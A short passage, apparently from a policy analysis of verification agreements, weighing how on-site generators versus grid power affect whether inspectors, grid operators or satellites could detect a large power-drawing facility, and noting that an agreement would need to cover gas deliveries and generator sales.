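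Generating power on site would also give satellites more to detect. An off-grid site has engines or turbines, their exhaust and usually a gas pipeline, and it gives off about two and a half times as much heat as a grid-powered site. A grid-powered site needs a substation and a power line, but many factories and power stations already have those. The main advantages of small generators are that a state can install them in weeks and in places the grid does not reach.

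On-site engines could matter more in a small country. If the average load on its grid were 5 GW, a site drawing 170 MW would account for 3.4% of it. Grid engineers would notice that, and neighboring countries that share the network might too. On-site engines would keep that load off the grid, but a small country would probably have to import them, and the foreign seller would have a record of the sale.

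Small generators would also become more useful to a state if an agreement gave inspectors reliable access to its utility records, because an off-grid site would escape a search that might find one connected to the grid. The agreement would also need to cover gas deliveries and generator sales.
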